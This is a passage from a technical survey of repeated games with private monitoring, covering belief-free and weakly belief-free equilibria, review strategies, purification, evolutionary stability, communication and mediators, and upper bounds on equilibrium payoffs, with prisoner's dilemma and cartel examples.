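With signals as noisy as those in the example, belief-free strategies cannot give both players more than 0.9375, however patient they are. Kandori explains the loss with a formula of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce. The best payoff under cooperation is the cooperative payoff minus g/(L−1), where g is the gain from defecting and L is the probability of the most incriminating signal after a defection divided by its probability after cooperation. Here g = 0.5 and L = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the loss is 0.5/8 = 0.0625. The loss arises because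 players must sometimes punish after a false alarm, and when player 2 punishes player 1, player 1's payoff falls and player 2's doesn't rise.

Better information reduces the loss. Iwasaki and colleagues show this for firms that meet in many markets and pool the signals from all of them before deciding whether to punish. Their strategy is also belief-free, and it yields a higher payoff per market than separate strategies when there are enough markets. With two markets and the running example's numbers, their formula gives no gain, because the total is at most 1.875, twice the 0.9375 for one market.

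As monitoring errors vanish, belief-free strategies can approximate every feasible payoff pair above the minimax in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect. Olszewski's counterexample is the battle of the sexes, a coordination game. If both players choose B, they get 2 and 1; if both choose O, they get 1 and 2; otherwise both get 0. Each player can guarantee herself 2/3. Payoffs of 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2 are feasible and meet both guarantees, so a folk theorem would include them, at least as a limit. But in any belief-free equilibrium where player 1 gets 4/3, player 2 gets at least 5/6, whatever the signals and however patient the players are. All belief-free equilibrium payoffs in this game are averages of its one-period equilibrium payoffs.

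Olszewski's proof of the general bound starts from the fact that, in any period, every action in player 1's regime is a best reply, including the one that pays least today. Her payoff therefore can't exceed a weighted average of that smallest payoff today and the highest continuation payoff tomorrow. Repeating the step for every later period bounds her payoff by a discounted average of such minimums. Her indifference makes her beliefs irrelevant, but it also limits her payoff, because player 2 can't reward her with a favorable action unless all the actions in her regime do well against it.

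### Forming a belief about the last signal only

Kandori relaxes the requirement slightly. In a weakly belief-free equilibrium, a player's continuation strategy is a best reply whatever the others' histories were up to and including their last actions. She still needs a belief about the signals they have just received, which she gets directly from the signal probabilities.

For strategies that depend only on the last action and signal, Kandori replaces sets of continuation payoffs with a "reduced game". It has the same actions as the stage game, but its payoffs are the discounted values of taking those actions today and following the strategies from tomorrow. The strategies are weakly belief-free if, after any action profile, the last signals and the strategies together produce a correlated equilibrium of the reduced game. This builds on the earlier observation that continuation play under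 private monitoring is a correlated equilibrium, but here the correlating device does not grow over time because it consists of one period's signals.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1/2 and l = 1/6, in which the players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. The signals are far from independent. If both players cooperate, at most one sees a bad signal. If only one defects, the most likely outcome is a good signal for the defector and a bad one for the cooperator. With δ = 0.99, the reduced game is as follows.

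| Player 1's action | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6413 | 0.6291 |
| D | 0.6425 | 0.6279 |

Player 1 now wants to do the opposite of what player 2 does, so the reduced game is chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The signals tend to put the players in opposite positions, and when they alternate between these positions, one player's punishment is the other's reward, so less value is lost than under belief-free punishment. The players' combined payoff is above 1.2, while no belief-free equilibrium of this game gives them more than 8/7, or about 1.14.

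The players also strictly prefer the actions their strategies prescribe, so the same strategies survive small changes in the payoffs, the signals or the discount factor. The margin is small, though. A player who cooperated and saw a good signal must be willing to cooperate again. If her partner cooperated too, he is equally likely to have seen a good or a bad signal, so she is willing only because cooperating against a defector gains 0.27 per cent more than defecting against a cooperator. By Kandori's equations, this figure approaches about 6 per cent as δ approaches 1. A modest change in the signals could therefore destroy the equilibrium, which doesn't exist for discount factors below 0.9895.

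### Blocks of periods

A full folk theorem for games other than the prisoner's dilemma requires players to coordinate more than belief-free strategies allow. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved such a theorem in 2006 for almost perfect monitoring by dividing the game into blocks of L periods and applying the belief-free condition only at the start of each block. At that point each player is in a good or a bad state, and each state comes with a plan for the whole block. Both plans are best replies whatever state the other player is in, and a player's payoff depends only on the other player's state. The states correspond to R and P, with a block in place of a period. Within a block, players do act on beliefs, but signals are nearly perfect, so each player is almost sure of what the other has seen.

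When signals are noisy, players can judge each other more accurately by waiting and reviewing many signals together. Hitoshi Matsushima used such reviews in 2004 to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication*, gives the example of a player who sees a good signal with probability 0.6 on a day when her partner cooperates and 0.3 on a day when he defects. One day's signal is weak evidence of what he did. Over a year, she expects 219 good days from a constant cooperator and about 110 from a constant defector, with a standard deviation of about nine in each case. If she waits until the end of the year and punishes only if she has seen fewer than, say, 165 good days, she will hardly ever punish a partner who always cooperates, and the loss from false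 alarms nearly disappears.

Independent signals keep her partner from learning how the review is going. If the signals are correlated, his own may suggest in November that she has already counted 250 good days, and he could then defect for the rest of the year with little risk. To prevent this, she would need to start punishing again at some point, and the players would have to coordinate on when.

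Sugaya combines the two constructions by replacing each period of Hörner and Olszewski's block with a review lasting T periods. During a long review, a player gradually learns what her partner is doing and can infer what he saw earlier, which may change her view of her own best action. To solve this, Sugaya has each player announce her next action at the end of a review. If the announcement is wrong given her partner's history, he adjusts his strategy to make following it optimal for her, but also punishes her for the error. She therefore has to form a belief when she makes the announcement but can ignore beliefs while she carries it out. In the 2012 paper, the announcements are public messages that don't directly affect payoffs. In Sugaya's general folk theorem, players communicate through their actions instead.

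This result establishes which payoffs very patient players can achieve, but it is of little use for predicting what two firms would do. The blocks must be long enough for accurate reviews, and the players must be patient enough that the payoffs from a whole block hardly matter. Iwasaki and colleagues set the theorem aside because they judged the strategies too complicated and the required patience too extreme.

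### When a small shock breaks the tie

Belief-free strategies require a player to respond to her signals even though she gains nothing by doing so. In the example, a player in R should defect with probability 5/7 after d and never after c, but both actions are worth the same to her after either signal, so she has no reason to deviate from the rule.

The standard defense of such randomizing is John Harsanyi's purification argument, in which small private variations in payoffs replace deliberate randomizing. This could work for Bhaskar and Obara's mixture, but it is harder when the probabilities must depend on history. A small shock in favor of defecting breaks the tie the same way after c as after d, so a player would stop responding to her signal unless the shocks also changed her partner's strategy in a way that gave her a reason to respond.

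Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, examined strategies of Ely and Välimäki's type under perfect monitoring. In Kandori's summary of their results, these strategies cannot be purified by strategies that remember only one period, but they can be purified by strategies with infinite memory. They conjecture that no finite memory is long enough, and that the same is true with private signals. Defenders of belief-free equilibria can therefore reply that purification is possible, but it removes the simplicity that made the strategies attractive. Kandori's own equilibrium avoids the problem because its players are never indifferent.

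Results on the robustness of belief-free equilibria differ for shocks to preferences and shocks to signals. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) cites a theorem by Marcin Pęski that supports critics of these equilibria. If strategies depend on a finite past, preferences are subject to small private shocks, and there are infinitely many signals that are sufficiently connected, then every equilibrium only repeats equilibria of the stage game. The paper also cites a theorem by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that favors belief-free equilibria, because generically only they survive small changes in the monitoring structure.

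### Invasion by defectors

Heller's own objection concerns small changes in how opponents behave. Suppose the members of a large population are repeatedly paired to play the game, and all use the belief-free strategy, starting in R. A few newcomers defect in every period. Against the incumbents they get 0.9375, the same as the incumbents get against one another, because every strategy does equally well against the belief-free strategy. When two newcomers meet, each gets 0. An incumbent who meets a newcomer gets −0.3125, because she cooperates at first and returns to cooperation after false c signals.

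If a tenth of the population are newcomers, they earn 0.844 on average and the incumbents earn 0.8125. Newcomers earn more however many of them there are, and the gap widens as they spread. If more successful strategies become more common, everyone eventually defects.

Heller generalizes this in three steps. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does strictly better than any rare alternative in a population containing both, apart from alternatives that always lead to the same behavior. Only trivial belief-free equilibria, in which players repeat equilibria of the stage game regardless of history, can be evolutionarily stable. Neutral stability allows the rare alternative to do equally well, but still only trivial belief-free equilibria can meet it in generic games, where payoffs satisfy no special equalities, if signals are at least slightly informative. Under his weakest test, an equilibrium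 fails only if some finite sequence of invasions leads from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. Nontrivial belief-free equilibria still fail in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

Heller shows that Bhaskar and Obara's belief-based equilibria also fail the weakest stability test. In the running example, a permanent defector earns as much against the mixture as the mixture earns against itself, but against another defector it earns 0, while the mixture would earn −0.196. By contrast, Kandori's weakly belief-free strategy is evolutionarily stable because its incentives are strict. Some of the strict equilibria with nearly public signals are also evolutionarily stable. Signals are correlated in both cases, and Heller leaves open whether any strategy could sustain stable cooperation with independent signals and no communication.

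The objection assumes that many pairs play the same game and that people copy whatever has earned more, so its weight depends on the application. These assumptions may suit a population of small traders, but the objection is less obviously a reason to doubt an agreement between two particular firms, each of which knows the other's strategy and has nobody else to imitate.

### Depending on an exact discount factor

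With transition probability q = 5/7, the strategy is an equilibrium only if δ is exactly 0.5. If both players use it and δ is 0.51, cooperating is strictly better than defecting in every period, whatever either player has seen, so neither would ever punish. If δ is 0.49, defecting is strictly better in every period.

The error has little effect on payoffs. At δ = 0.51, a player who faces this strategy gets 0.936 if she always cooperates, 0.924 if she always defects, and a payoff between the two under any other plan. Following the prescribed strategy therefore gives her less than 0.012 below her best reply, so the strategies remain an approximate equilibrium. An exact equilibrium requires the assumption that both players know δ precisely.

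The earlier result of Cavounidis and colleagues, that independent errors leave only permanent defection once this assumption is dropped, is one case of a more general theorem about Blackwell equilibria, whose strategies form an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. The theorem covers independent signals with full support, in stage games where, whenever the players randomize, at least one of them strictly prefers one of the actions she uses to another on the basis of today's payoffs alone. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies this condition because defecting always gives a higher payoff today. In all such games, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is to repeat the one-period equilibrium forever.

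The proof starts from the first period in which any player randomizes or responds to a signal. Until then, play has followed a fixed schedule, so with independent errors a player's signals carry no information about her partner's. She therefore faces the same problem after every history, and any two actions that she takes with positive probability must be equally good. This must hold over an interval of discount factors. A discounted payoff is a power series in δ, and two power series that agree on an interval agree term by term. The two actions must therefore give her the same payoff today, and in the prisoner's dilemma they don't. So no such period exists, play never depends on signals, and each player does best to defect.

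Each of the theorem's conditions matters. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example with a hawk–dove game that has a one-period equilibrium in which both players choose each action with equal probability. In odd periods both play dove, which is not an equilibrium of the one-period game. In even periods each player responds to the last signal so that a partner who played dove faces hawk and dove with equal probability, while a partner who played hawk almost certainly faces hawk. This threat deters playing hawk in odd periods at every discount factor δ above 0.8. The players don't need to know δ, because current payoffs alone make them indifferent in even periods.

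Correlated errors make cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, where four fifths of each player's errors are shared, one-period mutual punishment is an equilibrium at every δ from 0.796 upwards. It is therefore a Blackwell equilibrium, and the players mostly cooperate in it. Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a special case and leave open what would happen if random payoff shocks purified the mixing.

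### Retaliation in the laboratory

The belief-free strategy implies that retaliation must be more frequent when signals are less accurate, which an experiment can test. When signals are accurate, a defector is likely to be caught, so a low probability of retaliation is enough to deter defection. In the running example with δ = 0.9, the probability q of switching to punishment after d changes with signal accuracy as follows.

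| Probability that a signal is correct | Probability of punishing after d |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.139 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 |
| 0.99 | 0.057 |

Hitoshi Matsushima, Tomomi Tanaka and Tomohisa Toyama had subjects play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals and no communication. Heller reports that their 2013 results differ substantially from the belief-free prediction, since subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate, the reverse of the pattern in the table. People would behave this way if they treated a bad signal as evidence about what the other player had done and reacted more strongly when the evidence was better. Players in a belief-free equilibrium have no reason to do this, because what they learn about the other player from a signal does not affect which action is best.

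## Communication, mediators and bounds on payoffs

The recursion for public signals fails under private monitoring because no history is common to all the players. Players can create one by communicating. Members of the lysine cartel did this by reporting their sales each month, although they could lie, and Ajinomoto hid part of its sales.

### Messages in place of public signals

McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, describe the usual timing. In each period the players choose actions, receive their private signals and then announce messages simultaneously. Everyone hears every message, so the list of past messages is a public history. Suppose that actions depend only on this list, and that each message depends only on the list and the signal just received. The full-history value W_i then depends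 only on the list too, and the posterior drops out as it did with public signals. If ρ is the rule by which players turn signals into messages m, player i's payoff is

v_i = (1−δ) u_i(a) + δ Σ_m P(m | a, ρ) w_i(m).

A player can influence a public signal only through her action. With communication, she also chooses her own message, so the incentive conditions have to rule out cheating, lying, or doing both.

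Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima used a recursion of this kind in 1998. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, it describes only some of the equilibrium payoffs, but enough to prove a folk theorem. Olivier Compte published another folk theorem with communication that year. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to firms that have agreed to share security information and privately judge whether the others are doing so.

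### Why a player would tell the truth

As McLean and colleagues explain, Kandori and Matsushima make each player's future payoff independent of her own message, so she gains nothing by lying.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.5 and independent errors, suppose that the players report their signals after every period. Player 1's continuation payoff is 0.9375 if player 2 reports c and 0.625 lower if he reports d. Her own report affects only his payoff. The same drop deterred defection under the belief-free strategy, which also gave a payoff of 0.9375. The players can carry out the punishments because belief-free play can deliver every combination of payoffs between 0.0625 and 0.9375. Reporting every period gains them nothing here because punishing after a false alarm still destroys value.

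A third player makes it possible to avoid that loss. If firm 3's report suggests that firm 1 cut its price, the firms can shift future sales from firm 1 to firm 2. This punishes firm 1 without changing total profit, and firm 3 neither gains nor loses from the transfer. Kandori and Matsushima's conditions require that, for any pair of players, the other players' signals reveal a deviation by either member and show which of the two deviated. If firm 3 loses the same customers whoever cuts the price, it can't tell which firm to punish. A two-player game has no third player to provide these signals.

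Compte's equilibria also reduce the loss by having players delay their reports for several periods. Let δ = 0.9 in the running example and let the players report every second period. Player 1 is punished only if both of player 2's signals were d. False alarms are rare, so a single defection is unlikely to trigger the punishment, which must therefore be harsh, a drop of 0.772 in her continuation payoff. This deters her from defecting in either period, but she bears the expected loss from punishment only once every two periods. Each player then gets 0.967 instead of 0.9375. With δ = 0.99 the players can wait three periods and get 0.979. At δ = 0.9, a three-period delay would need a drop of 8.6, which is impossible because payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5.

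Like Matsushima's reviews, this delay in communication relies on independent errors. With ε = ξ = 0.05, a player who has cooperated and received the signal c is almost sure that she can't be punished, so she defects in the second period. In 2009 Ichiro Obara extended delayed communication to correlated signals.

### Making the truth strictly better

If a player is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, the slightest reason to lie would upset her truth-telling, and belief-free play has the same weakness. McLean and colleagues ask when every deviation, in actions or in messages, can be made to lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount η, measured in one-period payoffs. They exempt only deviations that change neither her action nor anybody's future payoffs.

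Correlated signals make this possible because they let the players check one report against another. With ε = ξ = 0.05, a player who has cooperated and received c believes with probability 0.944 that her partner also received c, while after d the probability is 0.5. Her report therefore implies a prediction of his. Suppose her continuation payoff falls with the squared error of that prediction. Whichever signal she received, lying raises the expected squared error by 0.444², or 0.198. This kind of incentive, called a scoring rule, also appears in Kandori and Matsushima's paper, though McLean and colleagues point out that it is no longer strict in the limit for some of the payoffs in their folk theorem.

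In the running example with independent errors, both reports imply the same prediction, 0.9, so a player loses nothing by lying. She could ignore her signal and report d at random one time in ten undetected. This version of the example therefore fails the first condition of McLean and colleagues' folk theorem, which requires any deviation that leaves the distribution of messages unchanged to lower the deviator's current payoff by at least η.

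The second condition requires deviations by two different players to shift the messages in different directions, unless those deviations also lower the deviators' current payoffs. The theorem further requires that, in the profile that is best for a player and in the one that holds her to her minimax payoff, her own action is better than any alternative by at least η. In both profiles, the others' deviations must also be detectable without her message. When the players can report everything they see, the first two conditions are weaker than Kandori and Matsushima's, because they use all the messages, not just those of the players outside the pair.

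Because η is measured in one-period payoffs, a deviation lowers a player's discounted payoff by only (1−δ)η, which vanishes as players become patient. McLean and colleagues prove that this loss cannot shrink more slowly than 1−δ. If it did, then after every history some message would have to be followed by a payoff lower by a fixed amount, and a long enough run of such messages would push payoffs below any bound.

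### News that travels through a network

The folk theorems so far assume that everyone hears every message. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbors' actions and can talk only to their neighbors. The observations are exact, so the problem is relaying them to distant players without distortion.

Benso's folk theorem holds for every game with enough variety in its payoffs if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any single player is removed. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown that this condition is necessary. With three players in a line, each end player can learn what the other did only from the middle player, who may lie. In a ring of four, both of a deviator's neighbors see the deviation and can report it to the player opposite.

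A player who sees a deviation sends her neighbors the deviator's name, the date and a random number as an authentication key. They pass this message on in blocks of periods whose length depends on the longest cycle in the network. If that cycle has length four, there is one block of five periods. A player can recognize some lies because the news could not yet have reached the sender, or because she knows the sender saw something else. She then sends on a message identifying the false report. Once all players know who deviated, they punish the deviator and are later rewarded for doing so. This reward tempts players to accuse innocent neighbors, so the protocol must withstand false reports as well as failures to report.

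### Secrets kept by a mediator

Private messages can create incentives even when everybody sees the same results. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025), also circulated as *Dynamic Correlation as an Incentive Device*, studies a worker who meets a new client each period. The client accepts or rejects him, and if accepted he privately works or shirks. The output is public, so this isn't a game with private monitoring.

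The worker gets w when he is accepted and an extra r if he shirks. Without a mediator, his best equilibrium payoff is w − r/(L−1), provided he is patient enough, where L is the probability of bad output after shirking divided by its probability after effort. The loss r/(L−1) is the same as in the belief-free prisoner's dilemma. With w = 1, r = 0.5 and L = 9, his best payoff is 0.9375.

A firm that sends private messages can give the worker more. When it has promised him a high future payoff, it secretly draws one of two instructions, telling him either that he can shirk this time without consequences or that he should work, with a minimal penalty for bad output. The client doesn't know which instruction the worker received and accepts because the first is unlikely enough. The worker strictly benefits from being allowed to shirk, and the prospect of such a period makes effort worth more to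 him. Without the firm, a worker who sometimes shirks has to be indifferent between working and shirking, so he can't benefit from shirking.

Bad luck eventually lowers the worker's promised payoff so far that only public messages remain. Even with optimal messages, the combined payoff of the worker and the clients stays below the efficient level by a margin that doesn't vanish as the players become more patient. Vong shows that differences in what the parties know can provide incentives over time. The problem remains recursive because the firm needs to track only the payoff it has promised the worker.

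How much such secrecy can achieve depends on patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, compare a game in which everyone sees the signals with one in which only a mediator sees them and advises the players. If the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's, the shortfall from efficiency shrinks as the same power of 1−δ in both games, so patient players gain little from secrecy. With finitely many actions, the shortfall is of order √(1−δ), apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Sugaya and Wolitzky trace the large gains in earlier work to settings in which players can't compensate each other with future payoffs. The two-player example with delayed reports is such a setting, because a punished player's loss benefits nobody.

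### A bound from perfect monitoring and a mediator

Models with messages show what players could achieve if they talked. Finding what they can achieve without talking would require solving for their beliefs after every history. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) avoid this by bounding the payoffs from above. With two players, they replace the private signals with a more favorable arrangement, in which everyone sees all the actions and a mediator privately recommends an action to each player in each period.

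The bound holds if the players are patient enough. Let d_i be the most player i can ever gain today by disobeying a recommendation, and let m_i be her minimax payoff, the lowest the others can hold her to. The condition is that some feasible payoff pair v satisfies

δ > d_i / (d_i + v_i − m_i) for both players.

The condition ensures that a player who expects v_i for obeying and m_i for disobeying never wants to disobey. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.5, d_i is 0.5, m_i is 0 and v_i can be 1, so δ must exceed one third. When the condition holds, the players cannot achieve a higher weighted sum of payoffs under any private signals than in the mediated game, for any nonnegative weights.

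To compute the bound, Sugaya and Wolitzky change the operator of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti in one respect. Promises to players who obey still have to come from the current set of payoffs, but a player who disobeys always gets m_i afterward. If a_i is the recommended action and γ_i(a) the promise after the profile a, the constraint is

(1−δ) E[u_i(a) | a_i] + δ E[γ_i(a) | a_i] ≥ (1−δ) max over a_i′ of E[u_i(a_i′, a_−i) | a_i] + δ m_i.

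Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the set of all feasible payoffs, leads to the bound. This works because, if everyone obeys the mediator, each player can infer the other's recommendations from the other's actions. Continuation play is then common knowledge, unlike under private monitoring.

The other player may be unwilling to carry out the threat of m_i, since holding someone to her minimax payoff can lower his own payoff. The mediator therefore hides the punishment by recommending every other profile with small probability, even when nobody has deviated. When player 1 disobeys, player 2 sees her action but doesn't know what the mediator told her to do. If the mediator then tells him to punish her, he thinks the instruction is one of the random ones and follows it. He never believes that she has deviated, because random instructions are always far more likely than a mistake.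 If the recommendations were public, he would know that she had deviated and might refuse to punish her.

To show that giving the players more information and a mediator yields an upper bound on payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky start from an extreme case in which the mediator sees everything and each player sees only her own recommendations and actions. This case can reproduce any private monitoring structure, because the mediator can draw the private signals itself and send them as messages. Sugaya and Wolitzky then show that the mediator could reveal its past recommendations without tempting anyone to disobey. When the condition on δ holds, at any efficient payoff pair, at most one of the two players gets too little to stay obedient after the disclosure. The mediator can choose to base its future recommendations only on what that player already knew, so the disclosure gives her nothing new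 to exploit. With three or more players, several could be tempted at once, and the argument fails.

In one example, two firms choose among four prices. Each firm's minimax payoff is 25 and the most it can gain from disobeying the mediator is 25, so δ must exceed 5/13. Let δ = 0.5. The highest feasible payoff for firm 1 that gives firm 2 at least 25 is 87.5. To favor firm 1, the mediator has it charge a low price while firm 2 charges the high one, which pays them 90 and 15. Firm 2 could get 25 more by also charging the low price, so its future payoff must be at least 50. Firm 1's future payoff is then at most 75, and its total payoff is at most 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 75 = 82.5, however prices are monitored.

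The same method is of little use in the running prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.5 its bound allows mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 1 each, and a payoff of up to 4/3 for one player, which is already the most she can get while the other gets at least 0. The bound has to hold for perfect monitoring as well as for signals that are wrong a tenth of the time, so it can't show how much the errors reduce payoffs. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the bound as exact for an observer who doesn't know how the players monitor each other, provided that either signals may depend on the whole past or the players can talk and have a correlating device at the start.

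### A game in which private signals do better

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show why the bound needs a condition. In the following game, the discount factor is 1/6, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Player 2's action | Player 1 plays U | Player 1 plays D | Player 1 plays T | Player 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, −3 |
| M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
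| R | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −6, −3 | 0, 3 |

Only (U, L) gives the players more than 3 in total. Player 1 gains 1 today by playing D instead of U against L, so she needs a future reward for playing U. The only large one is her payoff of 6 from (T, M). The discount factor is 1/6, and payoffs after the next period add at most 0.2 in total. If (T, M) follows with probability p and she gets at most 3 otherwise, she needs [6p + 3(1−p)]/6 + 0.2 ≥ 1, so p must be at least 3/5.

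With perfect monitoring, player 2 knows that (U, L) has just occurred. When the mediator tells him to play M, he expects T with probability at least 3/5. Playing L instead gains him 6 against T and loses him at most 6 otherwise, so he gains at least 1.2 in expectation. Obeying can raise his payoff from later periods by at most 0.6. He therefore plays L, the reward disappears, and the players' payoffs can't add up to more than 3.

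Suppose instead that player 1 privately plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3 in the first period, while player 2 plays L. After U he receives the signal m for certain. After D he receives m or r with equal probability. In the second period, player 1 plays T if she played U and B if she played D. Player 2 plays M after m and R after r. His posterior belief after m that she played U is

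(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

He therefore thinks T and B are equally likely, so he is indifferent between M and L and willing to play M. Player 1 gets 2 today and 6 tomorrow from U, or 3 today and 0 tomorrow from D, and both are worth 3 in today's units. If the players then repeat (D, L), which is an equilibrium of the one-period game, their payoffs add up to about 3.28 on average.

Private monitoring does better here because m pools two histories that player 2 would treat differently if he could tell them apart. The condition on δ fails by a wide margin at δ = 1/6. Player 2 loses 6 today by playing M against T, and no continuation payoff he could be promised at this δ makes up for that. Sugaya and Wolitzky give 19/25, or 0.76, as the lowest discount factor for which the condition holds, but applying their formula to the payoffs in the table gives 59/77, or about 0.766.

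### Averaging away the private histories

A looser bound works for any number of players and any discount factor. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, start with what has to hold after each private history in equilibrium. Player i's continuation value must be at least what she would get from her best action today followed by her minimax payoff:

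V_i(h_i) ≥ (1−δ) max over a_i of E[u_i(a_i, a_−i) | h_i] + δ m_i.

They then average both sides over player i's own histories at date t. The left side becomes her expected payoff from date t on, calculated before the game starts. On the right, the average of the best payoffs is at least the best average payoff, which is the same inequality that made information valuable to a player facing a fixed opponent. The resulting condition contains no beliefs:

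expected payoff from t on ≥ (1−δ) max over a_i of E[u_i(a_i, a_−i)] + δ m_i.

This is the constraint on a player who must choose her deviation for date t in advance, without using any of her signals. It is weaker than the true constraints, so it can only enlarge the set of payoffs.

For the prisoner's dilemma, let x be the probability that both players cooperate and z the probability that only player 1 does. In the best symmetric case, z is also the probability that only player 2 does. Each player gets x + (1.5 − 0.5)z = x + z. A player who defects gets 1.5 whenever the other cooperates, which has probability x + z, and then 0. The condition is

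x + z ≥ (1−δ) × 1.5 × (x + z),

so either nobody ever cooperates or δ is at least one third. Below that value, no monitoring structure supports any cooperation, however the signals are correlated. The belief-free strategy with errors of ten per cent required 5/12. What the players can do between the two values depends on the signals, about which this bound says nothing.

### When one player hardly affects the signals

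Pai and colleagues bound payoffs using the signals themselves. They borrow a measure from computer science, differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the output of a calculation. Here it limits how much one player's action can change the signals. For two numbers κ and γ, the chance of any event E concerning all the players' signals must satisfy

P(E | a) ≤ e^κ P(E | a′) + γ

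whenever the profiles a and a′ differ in one player's action. If both numbers are small, nobody can learn much about any single player. Pai and colleagues also scale the stage payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

Their proof uses the two-layer definition of the continuation value directly. In the deviation described earlier, player i plays a_i*, her best action today given her posterior belief after h_i, and then continues as if she had followed her strategy. In equilibrium this can't pay, so

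(1−δ) × (her gain today) ≤ δ Σ μ_i(h_−i | h_i) σ(a | h) [P(y | a) − P(y | a_i*, a_−i)] W_i(h, a, y),

where the sum runs over the others' histories, the actions and the signals. Every W_i lies between 0 and 1. For given histories and actions, the sum over signals is therefore at most the total of the positive differences in square brackets. These are the signals that the prescribed action makes more likely, and taking them together as the event E gives

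P(E | a) − P(E | a_i*, a_−i) ≤ (1 − e^−κ) P(E | a) + γ ≤ κ + γ.

Because the limit holds for every h_−i, it also holds for the average over them, whatever the posterior weights are. Dividing by 1−δ gives

gain today ≤ δ(κ + γ)/(1−δ).

The posterior appears in the definition of the continuation value, but the argument does not require computing it. After every history that can arise in equilibrium, each player is within a bounded amount of a best reply to what she expects the others to do in that period. Play in each period is therefore an approximate correlated equilibrium of the stage game, with the private histories as the correlating signals.

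The factor δ/(1−δ) is 1 when δ = 0.5, 9 when δ = 0.9 and 99 when δ = 0.99, so the bound weakens quickly as players become more patient. In the running example, a defection raises the probability of a d from 0.1 to 0.9. We can therefore set κ = 0 and γ = 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.8 on the gain at δ = 0.5. Defecting gains only 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the bound rules out nothing. If signals were wrong 45 per cent of the time, γ would be 0.1. Still at δ = 0.5, a player could then cooperate with probability at most 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 after any history on the equilibrium path.

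The result is stronger in large groups. Suppose each of n players privately sees the share of players who cooperated, plus her own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. One player's action shifts each of the n readings by 1/n, which amounts to a combined shift of 10/√n standard deviations. With a million players, that action changes the probability of any event by at most 0.004, and at δ = 0.9 nobody can be more than 0.036 from a best reply. With a thousand players, the limit on the change is about 0.126 and the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. If all thousand saw one common reading, the limit would again be 0.004.

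Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, state a related result in terms of channel capacity, the most information that the signals can carry about the actions. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. If it is much larger, a folk theorem holds for one class of monitoring structures.

### What talking adds

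Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna also bound equilibrium payoffs by the effect of one player's action on the signals. They measure how much a deviation changes the signals that rivals see, whereas Pai and colleagues' condition covers all the signals jointly, including the deviator's own. The difference matters when a deviation changes how the signals are related but not how often each one occurs.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player receives signal c half the time, whatever anyone does. If both cooperate, their signals agree with probability 0.95. If either defects, they agree with probability 0.5. Player 2's own signals contain no information about whether player 1 cooperated. Player 1 can therefore defect in every period without affecting what player 2 sees, and hence what he does. Without communication, permanent defection is the only equilibrium at every discount factor.

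If the players announce their signals after each period, their reports are ten times as likely to disagree after a defection as after mutual cooperation. Suppose δ = 0.9 and, after a disagreement, a public coin triggers permanent defection with a probability of about 13 per cent. A disagreement then lowers each player's continuation payoff by 0.123 on average, which is just enough to deter defection, and each player gets 0.944. Both players also strictly prefer to tell the truth, since a player who has cooperated and received c expects her partner to say c with probability 0.95, and saying d would lower her expected payoff by 0.1. A player who has defected can't hide it by lying, because her partner's signal is then unrelated to hers and the reports disagree half the time whatever she says.

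Awaya and Krishna (2016) found this effect in Stigler's model of secret price cuts. Each firm sees only its own sales, and the firms' sales are more closely correlated when all of them keep to the agreed price. For a fixed discount factor, Awaya and Krishna identified conditions under which firms that can talk earn close to the perfectly collusive profit, while profits in every equilibrium without communication are bounded away from it. The firms' reports needn't be verifiable, because each can be compared with the others. Pai and colleagues' bound, by contrast, would still hold if the players talked, because it is based on a limit to what they could learn by pooling all their signals.
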